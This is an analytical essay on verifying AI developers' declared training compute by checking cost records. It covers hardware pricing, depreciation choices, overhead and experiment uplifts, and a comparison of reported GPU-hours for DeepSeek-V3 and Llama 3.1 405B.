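The paper puts a TPU v4 at 28% of an H100's speed, so 10^25 FLOP would take about 25 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. With new chips and the paper's standard allowances for servers and networking, the hardware for this run costs $4.1 million on the low estimate, $9.6 million on the middle one and $22.6 million on the high one. If the auditor adopted the high estimate and Google paid the low one, Google could use 5.5 times its declared compute without spending more than the auditor expected.

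An auditor with access to Google's contracts would do better than this, because the contracts show what the company pays its suppliers. The auditor would still need a rule for dividing the design cost among the chips. If a chip cost $1 billion to design (an invented figure), that would add $2,000 to each of 500,000 chips or $1,000 to each of a million, a large difference for a chip that costs $2,203 to make. The company might also have charged the whole design cost to research years before the training run began, and then none of it would appear in the cost of the cluster.

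Google's cloud prices don't solve the problem, because they are what customers pay. Anthropic's Broadcom leases come to about $161 billion in rent, according to Tom's Hardware, and it has also committed at least $114.5 billion to Google for TPU capacity. A TPU-hour could therefore have one cost for Google, another under a Broadcom lease and a third on Google's cloud. Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium chips and GPUs from NVIDIA and AMD, and the filing doesn't list how much of each it uses, so no single hourly rate would fit its total spending.

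### Rates that institutions charge themselves

Public funders have long dealt with a similar problem, because universities own expensive equipment and want grants to pay for its use. In the United States, the rule is 2 CFR 200.468, reproduced in eCFR's *Specialized service facilities*, which lists computing facilities alongside wind tunnels and reactors. If the costs are material, the university must charge each federal grant for actual use, following a schedule of rates or an established method. The rates may recover only the total cost of the service and may not discriminate between federally funded work and other work, including the university's own projects. The university must adjust the rates at least every two years for earlier surpluses and shortfalls.

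Universities add their own rules. The University of Kentucky recalculates its rates every year and allows a surplus or deficit of up to 10% of annual operating expenses. Its service centres must charge approved rates, without discounts or free services, but can set different rates in advance for large volumes or off-peak use. The University of Illinois tells staff not to charge the federal government more than other users, even if the government is willing to pay more.

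Suppose a computing centre costs $2 million a year and expects to provide a million hours, so it charges $2 an hour. If researchers use only 800,000 hours, the centre is $400,000 short. If it adds the shortfall to the next year's costs, the rate rises to $2.40. The centre breaks even over the two years, but a project in the second year pays for machines that sat idle in the first. An auditor who divided that project's bill by $2 would overestimate its hours by 20%.

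Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, has similar rules for what it calls internally invoiced goods and services. UKRO's *Clarification on Charging Actual Indirect Costs* explains that a grant recipient can charge them only as unit costs. The unit cost may include actual overheads, but the recipient can't add the programme's usual 25% flat rate on top. The Austrian research agency FFG advises that recipients don't need an invoice, but they must document the use, when it took place and how they calculated the cost. The calculation must be part of their usual accounting practice. Innovation Israel's *Internally Invoiced Goods and Services* adds that the Commission will reject an allocation key that makes a service more expensive for EU projects than for others.

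These rates can be checked mainly because other people pay them. If a university overcharges a grant, the funder can compare the rate with what other departments pay, and a researcher billed for hours she didn't use will probably complain. The charges also have to add up to the facility's cost, so the university can't charge one project less without charging others more or reporting a deficit.

A commercial laboratory may well have detailed usage logs and internal prices, but these grant rules don't apply to its private spending, and its training team has no outside funder to object to a bad rate. A company preparing to sell shares does have a reason not to hide training costs under serving customers, because that would make its products look less profitable to investors. That reason doesn't apply to moving costs from a declared run to "experiments", since they stay within research and development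 and the profit on serving customers doesn't change.

A regulator could ask laboratories to follow the universities' example by setting one rate per type of chip in advance, applying it to every job and reconciling the charges with the cluster's total cost. This would make it harder for a laboratory to choose a convenient way of dividing costs after the run. The universities' rules help less with idle time, because a funder that pays only for the hours its project used has little reason to ask what the machines were doing the rest of the time. A laboratory would have to document those hours too.

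## Depreciation

Most of an owner's hourly cost is depreciation, which spreads the purchase price of hardware over several years. The owner decides how much of the price to charge to each year, so two companies can buy the same chips, use them identically and lawfully report hardware costs that differ by a factor of two.

### How accountants calculate the charge

The company first estimates the chip's useful life, which is the number of years it expects to use it, and its residual value, the price it expects to get for it at the end. Most big buyers of servers then use straight-line depreciation, as Sean explains in *GPU Depreciation Explained* (2026), an article on the finance site Second Order. This method charges the same amount each year:

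annual charge = (purchase cost − residual value) / useful life.

The eight-chip server in the previous section costs about $42,000 per chip, including its share of networking and storage. With a five-year life and no residual value, the depreciation charge is $8,400 per chip each year. The book value, which is the purchase cost minus accumulated depreciation, is $25,200 per chip after two years. If the company expected to sell each chip for $12,000 after five years, the charge would be $6,000 a year.

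Straight-line depreciation gives a chip the same annual charge whether it trains models all year or sits unused. Use matters only when the auditor divides that charge by the hours in use. The table shows this calculation for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which takes about 7.0 million accelerator-hours, and assumes no residual value.

| Useful life | Hourly charge, chips always in use | Cost of the run | Hourly charge, 70% use | Cost of the run at 70% use |
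|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1.60 | $11.2 million | $2.28 | $16.0 million |
| 4 years | $1.20 | $8.4 million | $1.71 | $12.0 million |
| 5 years | $0.96 | $6.7 million | $1.37 | $9.6 million |
| 6 years | $0.80 | $5.6 million | $1.14 | $8.0 million |
| Fully depreciated | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If the auditor assumes a useful life of three years and the developer uses six, the developer can train with twice its declared compute and still show the hardware cost that the auditor expects. If these are reversed, an honest developer appears to have used twice the compute it declared. Electricity, hosting and operations costs don't depend on the useful life, so including them reduces the difference. At 70% use, the total hourly cost is $3.03 for a three-year life and $1.89 for a six-year life, a factor of 1.6.

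Fully depreciated chips are a more extreme case. Their book value is zero, so the company records no further depreciation on them, although they do as much arithmetic as before. A run on such chips costs only about $5.2 million, for electricity, hosting and operations, compared with $14.8 million on chips that the company is still depreciating over five years. If an auditor expected the higher cost, the developer could use 2.8 times its declared compute without exceeding that cost. *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness* (Feeley, 2026) quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as expecting the company to keep using GPUs after it has fully depreciated them.

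Companies can also change a useful life partway through. According to Sean, the new life applies only from then on, and the company spreads the remaining book value over the remaining years. Suppose a company is depreciating a $42,000 chip evenly over four years and extends the life to six after two years. It spreads the remaining $21,000 over four more years, so the annual charge falls from $10,500 to $5,250. With a six-year life from the start, the charge would have been $7,000 a year, which is what an auditor who knew only the current life would expect. To get the right figure, the auditor needs the asset register, which lists the company's equipment with purchase dates, costs and lives.

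The charges don't have to be equal each year. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, an accounting scholar's analysis, Rajgopal (2026) notes that management decides both the life and how to distribute the charges within it. A front-loaded method, such as Epoch AI's formula, charges more in the early years. Under that formula, hardware loses about 28% of its value each year, so the $42,000 chip would be charged at $11,600 in the first year, $8,400 in the second and $6,100 in the third. Compared with a five-year straight-line schedule, this raises the calculated cost of a run on new chips and lowers it for a run on older ones.

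A write-down can disturb the pattern further. Rajgopal explains that under US rules, a company must reduce the book value of equipment to its market value if it expects using and selling the equipment to bring in less cash than the book value. The company then records a large cost that doesn't correspond to any computation, and every later run on those chips has a lower recorded cost.

### The lives companies use

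Large companies publish useful lives for their servers, but not separately for AI chips. The table is based mainly on figures Sean compiled from annual reports, including that of CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips.

| Company | Useful life of servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Five to six years | Cut some equipment from six years to five in January 2025 |
| Meta | Five to 5.5 years | Extended most equipment to 5.5 years in January 2025 |
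| Microsoft | Two to six years | Moved from four years to six in fiscal 2023 |
| Alphabet | Generally six years | None stated in its 2025 report |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Moved from five years to six in January 2023 |

Amazon shortened its useful-life estimate and Meta lengthened its own on the same day. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 attributed the change to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, and said that it had added $1.4 billion to the year's depreciation. Meta (2025) expected its change to reduce depreciation by about $2.9 billion in the same year. Meta had extended its estimate before, as Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years* shows. An auditor who compared the two companies' books would have seen computing become more expensive at Amazon and cheaper at Meta, for reasons unrelated to how much either company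 trained.

A published range may not be precise enough for an audit. Microsoft's report for the year to June 2026 gives servers and network equipment a useful life of two to six years, so the annual charge for a chip could vary by a factor of three. The company also depreciates leased equipment over the lease term if that is shorter than the useful life. It would therefore depreciate a chip with a six-year useful life over four years under a four-year lease.

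Microsoft has not changed its useful-life range for servers since fiscal 2024, according to Hudson Labs, but it has extended the life of its buildings. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* reports that the useful life of data centres and offices rose from 15 years to 25 at the start of fiscal 2027. This lowers the building's share of an hourly ownership cost. The newsletter techstock01, in *Microsoft*, explains that the change will also put more future leases outside reported capital expenditure, which reduced the forecast for 2026 from about $190 billion to $175 billion without any change in the company's plans. An auditor who used capital expenditure to estimate computing capacity would have wrongly concluded that Microsoft had cut its planned capacity.

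Outsiders cannot easily find the depreciation charge either. Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom* reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle do not list depreciation separately in their income statements. Microsoft, for example, includes AI training costs and the depreciation of research equipment in its research and development expenses, alongside salaries. A new US accounting standard will require companies to separate depreciation from other expenses, though most have until 2028 to comply. Even a separate total may combine the depreciation of chips with that of buildings. At Alphabet, servers and network equipment make up about 60% of the technical infrastructure, according to the copy of its filing on edgar.tools, and the rest is mainly data-centre land and buildings.

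### Are the lives too long?

Michael Burry, the investor portrayed in the film *The Big Short*, argues that technology companies are exaggerating their profits by depreciating chips too slowly. According to the Albany Advertiser, he objected that they were lengthening the useful lives they assume while buying chips with a product cycle of two to three years. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that Oracle could overstate its profits by about 27% and Meta by 21%.

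Some companies' decisions support his view. Amazon shortened the life of some of its servers because of AI. Microsoft recently declined to renew a 2023 contract for older NVIDIA chips from Oracle. Freedom Bunker's *Microsoft Pulls The Plug On Oracle AI Rental* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says the hardware no longer met Microsoft's specifications. Microsoft's decision is limited evidence, because other customers may still want the chips.

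Oracle replied that demand for older chips remained strong and that it was renewing contracts for four-year-old GPUs at 20% above the original price. If that is typical, a three-year life is much too short. Duprey (2026), in *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*, cites the price-data company Silicon Data as reporting that rents for some older chips are rising, and adds that NVIDIA says its chips are fully utilised at every cloud company it serves. Oracle and NVIDIA have an interest in making these claims, but the SemiAnalysis contract prices discussed earlier also show H100 rents rising by more than a third between October 2025 and March 2026.

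Burry accepts that old chips are earning money but attributes this to scarcity. In Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Warns Nvidia, AI Infrastructure Expansion Mirroring 1960s Computer Leasing Bubble*, he predicts that rents for old chips will fall when shortages of memory and power ease and newer chips arrive. He also objects that an NVIDIA chart showing that AI hardware keeps its value is based on a model of eight years of future rent rather than on resale prices. As a precedent, he cites the computer-leasing companies of the 1960s, which depreciated IBM's machines over eight years while IBM used four. The machines kept working, but their rents collapsed when IBM introduced a new generation, and by 1970 the leasing companies' shares had fallen by about 80%.

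The companies have the better evidence about old chips today. But Burry is right that this evidence comes from a shortage, and a six-year life for a chip bought in 2026 is a forecast up to 2032. Rajgopal adds that if old chips still rent at good prices, they are clearly useful, but that does not prove the accounting is correct.

An auditor can check compute without settling this dispute, but needs to know which useful life the developer assumed for its chips and when that assumption changed. If the developer's books and the auditor's expected cost both use six years, the assumption affects both figures equally, even if the chips last only three. If Burry's criticism persuades a company to shorten the life it assumes, its next training run will cost more in the books than an identical run the year before.

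### Buying a cluster and using it for one run

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimates that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, 20 times the $40 million cost of the final training run. An auditor who mistook the purchase price for the cost of the run would overestimate the compute by the same factor.

Straight-line depreciation can explain a gap of that size. Suppose the run took three months and the owner depreciated the $800 million over five years. The charge would be $160 million a year, or $40 million for the run. This matches the published estimate exactly, but partly by luck, since Epoch AI used its own formula and included electricity. The charge for the run would be $67 million with a three-year life and $33 million with a six-year life.

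Epoch AI's formula is less sensitive to the assumed rate of depreciation. When the researchers lowered the annual loss of value from about 28% to 21%, their cost estimates fell by 15% on average, and raising it to 34% increased them by 10%. With faster depreciation, a run uses up more of the hardware's value, but older hardware is also worth less when training starts, so the two effects partly cancel. This lower sensitivity helps outsiders estimate costs, but the formula won't reproduce the ledger of a company that uses straight-line depreciation.

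The estimates are also very uncertain. The paper's 90% range for the purchase cost of GPUs is half to twice the central estimate, or $400 million to $1.6 billion for GPT-4. For the cost of a run on GPUs, the range is 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate, or $12 million to $160 million. The paper's alternative estimate, from rental prices, is based on the assumption that OpenAI used Microsoft's cloud. If it did, Microsoft's books would show the hardware purchase and OpenAI's would show rent, so OpenAI may have recorded neither amount.

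### Possible repairs

A regulator could prescribe a useful life for audits, such as four years with no residual value. Companies could still use their own estimates in their published accounts. The auditor would take each chip's purchase date and price from the asset register and recalculate the depreciation charge. In the earlier example with chips always in use, the hardware cost of the run would be $8.4 million, whether the developer's books used three years or six.

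The auditor has to apply the prescribed life to the ledger as well as to the expected cost. Otherwise, a developer that depreciates its hardware over six years would show only two thirds of the expected hardware cost and could use 1.5 times its declared compute without that cost looking too high. Recalculating the ledger removes this error but not the problem of old chips, because a chip in its fifth year would still cost nothing. The auditor would also still depend on the developer for the number of hours to charge to the run.

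The auditor could value chips at replacement cost, which is what it costs today to buy the same computing capability, instead of at their purchase price. Old chips would then have a value even if they were fully depreciated, and developers that bought at different times would have comparable costs. If computation per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, the capability of a chip bought two years ago for $42,000 would cost about $22,000 today. But Rajgopal warns that "the same capability" is hard to define, because chips differ in speed, memory and energy use, and new ones may need new buildings, power and cooling. Companies don't disclose replacement costs, so the auditor would have to estimate them. During a shortage, the estimate could rise for chips that the developer had paid for years earlier.

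The simplest alternative is to charge every hour on an owned chip at the market rental rate, which removes depreciation from the calculation. At the $2.74 an hour reported for completed rentals in October 2026, 7.0 million hours cost $19.2 million, regardless of the chips' age or owner.

But like the dollar tests in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act, it can't expose a false declaration. If a developer used 14.0 million hours but recorded and declared only 7.0 million, both the recorded hours and the declared run would cost $19.2 million. Neither amount reflects what the developer actually spent on its chips, so the comparison no longer tests the books. Replacement cost has the same defect if the auditor uses it to calculate both amounts.

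If the auditor instead compares the rental value with the actual ledger, the gap between rents and ownership costs again affects the result. The run that would cost $19.2 million on rented chips costs $14.8 million on owned chips depreciated over five years and $5.2 million on fully depreciated ones.

A prescribed life is the most useful of these fixes because the recalculated charge is still based on what the developer paid for its chips. The auditor can check those payments against the suppliers' invoices, which also show how many chips the developer bought. For example, $168 million buys 4,000 chips at $42,000 each, and these could provide 35.0 million chip-hours in a year under any depreciation schedule.

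## Fixed uplifts for overheads, failed runs and experiments

Once an auditor has an hourly price for the chips, the uplift is the only figure still needed to calculate the expected cost. The earlier examples used an illustrative 25%. Depending on what the hourly price includes, the uplift might have to cover servers and networks, electricity and cooling, time lost when hardware fails, abandoned runs, synthetic data, post-training (the stages after the main run, such as teaching a model to follow instructions) and experiments. Hardware and electricity costs are predictable enough for a fixed percentage, but experiments can cost several times as much as the final training run, and the multiple varies widely between developers.

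### Servers, networks and electricity

Hardware overheads are fairly stable because large clusters need similar equipment. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* compares the price of an eight-GPU NVIDIA server with the price of eight separate GPUs. The server cost 1.54 times as much for the P100, 1.69 times for the V100 and 1.66 times for the A100, three chips released between 2016 and 2020. The paper uses the average, 1.64, for other chips. A cost breakdown of an H100 server implies only about 1.4, so the ratio changes. The paper's 90% range is 1.3 to 2.1.

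The network's 19% share of total hardware cost, given earlier, applies to clusters of fewer than 4,096 GPUs. The share is 20% in larger clusters, which need an extra layer of switches. Another expert consulted for the paper put the share at 10% to 20% for A100 clusters. An auditor who starts from the cost of the servers would therefore add between 11% and 25% for the network.

On average, out of every $100 that the paper attributes to hardware and electricity, $44 pays for chips, $29 for the rest of the servers, $17 for the network and $9 for electricity (the amounts sum to $99 because of rounding). The network therefore makes up 19% of the $90 hardware cost, but adds 23% to the $73 server cost and 39% to the $44 chip cost. An auditor who mistakenly added 19% to the server cost would underestimate the hardware cost by about 3.5%. Adding 23% to the chip cost alone would produce a larger error,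 because it would also leave out the other server costs.

Epoch AI uses the same factors in its data on GPU clusters, so those data don't independently confirm them. Together, the factors of 1.64 and 1.23 about double the price of the chips, and Epoch AI's 15% discount for large buyers reduces the multiple to 1.71. The right uplift for servers and networking is therefore 71% on the list price of a chip, about 23% on the price of a server, and zero on a cloud rent that already includes both.

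Electricity is even less of a problem. Epoch AI estimates a cluster's power demand by multiplying the chips' rated power by 1.82 to account for processors, switches and storage, and by 1.14 for cooling and power distribution. For cooling and distribution, the 2024 paper uses 1.1 for the largest cloud companies and 1.25 for everyone else. Using the wrong one of these two figures changes the electricity bill by about 14%, but the total cost by only about 1%.

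### Failures and abandoned runs

Engineers training BLOOM, an openly released language model, had one or two hardware failures a week on 384 A100s. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* concludes that failures hardly affect hardware value, since NVIDIA covers defects under warranty. But a failed chip can stop a whole training run, and the developer pays for all the other chips while they are idle.

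If each failure stopped the run for an hour, BLOOM's cluster would have lost about 0.9% of its time. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 16,000 chips would have about 62 failures a week and lose 37% of its time, or 9% if the engineers could restart it in 15 minutes. These stoppage times are hypothetical, and newer hardware may fail less often. Still, the percentage of time lost depends so much on the size of the cluster and the speed of recovery that one fixed uplift wouldn't suit every developer.

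This uplift is also easy to count twice. If the auditor calculates utilisation from the tokens processed over the whole rental period, that figure already reflects the stoppages. An allowance for failures makes sense only if the utilisation figure covers only the hours when the run was working.

Abandoned runs are harder to predict than broken chips. The best evidence comes from *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026), which uses internal logs from Kyutai, the AI lab that built the speech model Moshi. Of the 3,534 training runs in the detailed logs, 1,472 failed, but only four of these used more than one GPU-year of compute. Debugging and failed runs together took almost 14% of the project's compute, while the final training took less than 4%. An uplift on the final training would therefore have to be at least 350% to cover failures and debugging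 alone.

### Experiments

Designing Moshi and tuning its settings took 71% of the compute behind it. Another 11% went to safety analyses and to ablations, experiments that test whether a particular design choice helps. If the final runs made up 4% of the total, the uplift for everything else would be 2,400%.

Moshi is an extreme case, because Kyutai was a new lab building a new kind of model. López-Rauhut and colleagues found that developing the more conventional language model inside it took about 6.5 times the compute of that model's final run, compared with about 40 times for the main speech model. These multiples are equivalent to uplifts of about 550% and 3,900% within one project.

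Conventional language models can also need many experiments. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the final runs for Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the research institute Allen AI, took about 1.49 million GPU-hours and development took 6.85 million, which implies an uplift of 460%. For an earlier generation of Olmo, López-Rauhut and colleagues cite a finding that final training caused two thirds of the project's environmental impact. If impact is roughly proportional to compute, the uplift for that generation was 50%. An authority that set Allen AI's uplift from the earlier generation would have greatly underestimated the development compute for Olmo 3.

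The 2024 paper on training costs assumed much less experimentation. It put total development compute at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2, so the implied uplift was 20% to 300%. There was little evidence to base this range on. Training the smaller versions of GPT-3 had added at least 14% to the compute of the main run, and Meta had put the total cost of OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate GPT-3, at roughly twice that of the largest run.

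### What OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai spent

Later estimates for whole companies are higher. Epoch AI used press reports that OpenAI's compute expenses in 2024 included $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it estimated that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute during 2024. Because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research, Epoch AI added the two and got $5 billion for research and development.

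Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025. This window is one quarter later than the spending because models come out some time after they are trained. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The low values together give $130 million and the high values give $1.2 billion, though neither extreme is likely. For most of the other models, it estimated the training FLOP and converted them to dollars. The final runs came to about $500 million in total, roughly a tenth of the $5 billion.

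*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) extended the comparison to MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released about three months later. They priced those models' final runs with the expected-cost formula, without an uplift. They assumed an hourly price of $1.50 to $3 and a utilisation of 15% to 35% for most training, then repeated the calculation 50,000 times with random values centred on those ranges.

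The last column of the table converts each share into an uplift, which is one divided by the share, minus one.

| Company and spending period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Implied uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 940% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 710% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 340% |

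Denain and Wu say the error bars on all three are wide. OpenAI's ratio depends on the assumed two years. If the company had spread its research cost over three years, the final runs' share would fall to 8% and the uplift would rise to 1,150%. The underlying figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were forecasts.

MiniMax's ratio depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. At the top of that range, the run would account for 36% of the company's research and development compute spending. Without the Hailuo models, the final runs' share is 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%, which corresponds to an uplift of 330% to 1,460%. That share is too low, because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo. Z.ai's uplift may be too low, because the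 company disclosed only what it paid outside suppliers for compute, not what it spent on its own research hardware.

Even allowing for these errors, the implied uplifts are far higher than grant rates. MiniMax's, the lowest of the three, is nearly 14 times the 25% flat rate, which is the highest of the usual rates for indirect costs. A 25% rate would be enough only if the final run took 80% of the money, and a 7% rate only if it took 93%. Grant rates were never meant to pay for research, though, and the 23% addition for networking shows that a rate near 25% can be reasonable for physical overheads.

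The ratios are also unsuitable as standard rates because Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from an assumed hourly price, then divided it by actual spending. If MiniMax paid less per hour than they assumed, its final runs took a smaller share of the budget, and the true uplift is higher than 340%. An auditor who combined the 340% with that lower price would therefore expect too little spending. Deriving an uplift from published compute is also circular, like deriving a price from declared compute. If developers published half their true totals, the uplift would roughly double.

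The ratio can also change quickly within one company. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that OpenAI's research and development compute spending was projected to rise to about $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. If OpenAI's spending on all final runs had stayed at its 2024 level, their share of the total would have fallen to about 5%, and the uplift would have risen from 940% to almost 1,800%.

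An auditor who saw only the total compute bill would also have to allow for inference, the compute used to serve customers. Inference made up about a quarter of OpenAI's reported compute spending in 2024, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that it used roughly half of the company's compute in 2025. Anthropic's total is changing even faster. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), the company spent almost four times as much on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 as the $2.33 billion it spent a year earlier.

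### One budget under the EU's rules

The right uplift also depends on which computation the law includes in the declared total, because the uplift must cover whatever the developer paid for but didn't declare. The hypothetical budget below totals $100 million. The last column applies the European Commission's guidelines to a model near the 10^25 threshold.

| Use of compute | Cost | Declared? |
|---|---|---|
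| Main training run | $20 million | Yes |
| Final post-training | $4 million | Yes |
| Private synthetic data, including rejected samples | $6 million | Yes |
| Failed experiments in making synthetic data | $2 million | No |
| Trial versions of post-training | $6 million | No, if only people learn from them |
| Abandoned large run | $10 million | No, if the developer discards the model |
| Smaller experiments | $36 million | No |
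| Evaluations | $6 million | No |
| Reward models | $2 million | No |
| Training a teacher model | $8 million | No |

The developer declares compute that cost $30 million, so the uplift has to cover the other $70 million, or 233% of the declared cost. If the law required developers to count only the main run, as Heim and Koessler would prefer, the uplift would be 400%.

A developer's decisions can change this percentage even when the budget stays at $100 million. If the developer makes its synthetic data public, the guidelines allow it to leave out the $6 million spent on generating the data, and the uplift rises to 317%. If the engineers instead save a copy of the model halfway through the abandoned run and later train the final model from that copy, the first half of the run counts. This adds $5 million to the declared total and lowers the uplift to 186%.

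Some lines in the table are also hard to classify. The *Olmo 3* technical report (2025) describes about 47 days of pretraining followed by 9 days of post-training, in which the engineers ran each post-training stage several times with different settings. A developer has to declare the runs that went into the released model. If it used the others only to choose the best settings, it can argue that people merely learned from them. An auditor would need the developer's records to tell the runs apart, and with those records could add up the costs without an uplift.

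### Whether one percentage can work

A fixed uplift would save a great deal of work. Kyutai did thousands of runs for a single model with 7 billion parameters, and an auditor could not sensibly investigate each one. A published percentage would also let an honest developer calculate the expected figure in advance. Because the percentage covers everything at once, the developer would gain nothing by moving compute between headings such as "evaluation" and "failed runs". In grants, these are good reasons to accept some inaccuracy.

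A fixed uplift is too inaccurate for compute. The best single percentage for the three companies, using the geometric mean of their multiples, is about 620%. With that uplift, MiniMax would appear to have spent 0.6 times the expected amount and OpenAI 1.4 times, even if both had declared their compute truthfully. The developer just above the EU threshold spends only 1.22 times what its declaration implies, a smaller excess than OpenAI's. On a logarithmic scale, the spread between the three companies gives a one-sigma factor of about 1.55. Using this instead of the 1.3 assumed for the uplift in the earlier illustration raises the 95% limit from 2.8 to 3.5. Three companies are too few to measure the spread well, and some of it is estimation error, but an authority setting the rate would face the same uncertainty.

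A percentage uplift also relies on the assumption that experiments grow in proportion to the final run, which a dishonest developer can exploit. Suppose a developer with OpenAI's ratio spends $10 million on a declared run and $94 million on everything else, as the auditor expects. It then does a second, undeclared run of the same size, with no further experiments. This doubles its true compute but raises its spending by less than 10%, from $104 million to $114 million. Exceeding its declared compute by only 22% would raise spending by about 2%. A hidden run raises total spending by a smaller percentage when experiments take up more of the budget.

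Separate rates for different types of developer might reduce the spread. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments, since they can learn from publications or train on the outputs of better models. MiniMax fits this explanation, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But Z.ai is also behind the frontier, and its ratio is much closer to OpenAI's. A single rate for companies behind the frontier would have to cover both 340% and 710%.

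Separate rates for each phase of training work better for some costs than for others. The final post-training should have its own utilisation rate, because reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers) spends much of its time generating text, which uses chips less efficiently. Suppose a fifth of a model's declared FLOP come from this phase. If utilisation is 10% there and 40% elsewhere, the run costs 1.6 times as much as it would at 40% throughout. The auditor can include this rate directly in the calculation, but its value is uncertain, since Denain and Wu give 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix.

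The compute used for experiments is hard to predict even within a single phase. For Moshi's main model, the final post-training run took 0.9% of the compute spent on post-training. For a variant that generated speech data, it took 10.6%. The variant needed much less compute to develop because the engineers had already settled most of the design. An authority would have to set its post-training uplift at about 11,000% to cover the main model and 840% to cover the variant.

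A fixed percentage is therefore defensible for networking, electricity and perhaps storage, provided the authority states which price it applies to. For experiments and abandoned runs, the auditor needs recorded hours, but does not have to examine every run, because compute is very unevenly distributed among them. In the Moshi logs, which exclude the language model, 13% of the runs used 89% of the compute. A run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation takes about 7 million chip-hours, more than twice the total for the whole Moshi project. An auditor with complete logs could therefore ignore thousands of small experiments and ask about the few runs large enough to matter.

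## The method applied to published training runs

A few developers have published both a model's training compute and the accelerator-hours it took, so anyone can test part of the expected-cost calculation. The test here makes the same assumptions for every run: H100s in a 16-bit format, 40% utilisation, $2 an hour and no uplift. The expected hours are the run's FLOP divided by 1.42 × 10^18, the number of operations such a chip performs in an hour at that utilisation. If the reported hours are 1.5 times the expected hours, an auditor who knew only the hours would overestimate the compute by 50%.

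### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

The two best-known disclosures date from 2024. One is the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, by the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 37 billion of 671 billion. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the 37 billion figure, the formula 6 × P × D gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, for which the rule predicts 2.31 million hours. DeepSeek reports 2.788 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, so the ratio of reported to predicted hours is 1.21. An auditor who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would expect 41.8 million hours, 15 times the reported number.

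Part of the 21% excess arises because the token count covers only the main pretraining stage, while the total hours include later stages. Pretraining on the 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million hours. DeepSeek spent another 119,000 hours teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 on post-training. Excluding those later stages lowers the ratio to 1.15.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) reports 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining for Llama 3.1 405B. The rule predicts 26.7 million H100 GPU-hours for this run. Meta's model card lists 30.84 million, which is 1.16 times the prediction.

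Llama allows a further check because Meta's engineers measured utilisation, at 38% to 43% depending on how they divided the work among the chips. The assumed 40% falls within this range, but the run took 16% more hours than the rule predicts. Averaged over all the reported hours, utilisation was only 34.6%. Interruptions probably explain some of the gap. Meta's paper lists more than 400, most often caused by faulty GPUs. NVIDIA's published formula for measuring this model's utilisation divides the arithmetic in a training step by the time the step takes, so it ignores time when training has stopped. The model card's hours may also include post-training, which the 3.8 × 10^25 figure excludes.

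The ratio also depends on how FLOP are counted. NVIDIA's figure for Llama 3.1 405B is 2.17 × 10^16 operations per sequence of 8,192 tokens, which is 9% more than 6 × P × D gives. The difference is probably the arithmetic that relates tokens to one another, which the simpler formula omits. On NVIDIA's count, the run used 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the ratio falls to 1.06.

### Smaller and more recent runs

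Other runs fit the rule less well than the two with ratios near 1.2. Meta's model card also gives hours for two smaller Llama 3.1 models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Meta trained each on a little over 15 trillion tokens, and the table uses 15 trillion to calculate their FLOP.

*Apertus* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter language model that the Swiss AI Initiative, a group of public institutions, trained on the Alps supercomputer. The paper estimates that training used 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and took around 6 million hours on GH200s, which contain GPUs of the same generation as the H100.

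*Search From the Start* (2026), a study of much smaller language models, gives the FLOP for each of its main runs and the total hours for each type of chip. Two runs used H200s, which have the same peak performance as H100s, and eight used the newer B200s.

| Training run | Training compute (FLOP) | Expected hours | Reported hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.31 million | 2.79 million | 1.21 |
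| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 26.7 million | 30.8 million | 1.16 |
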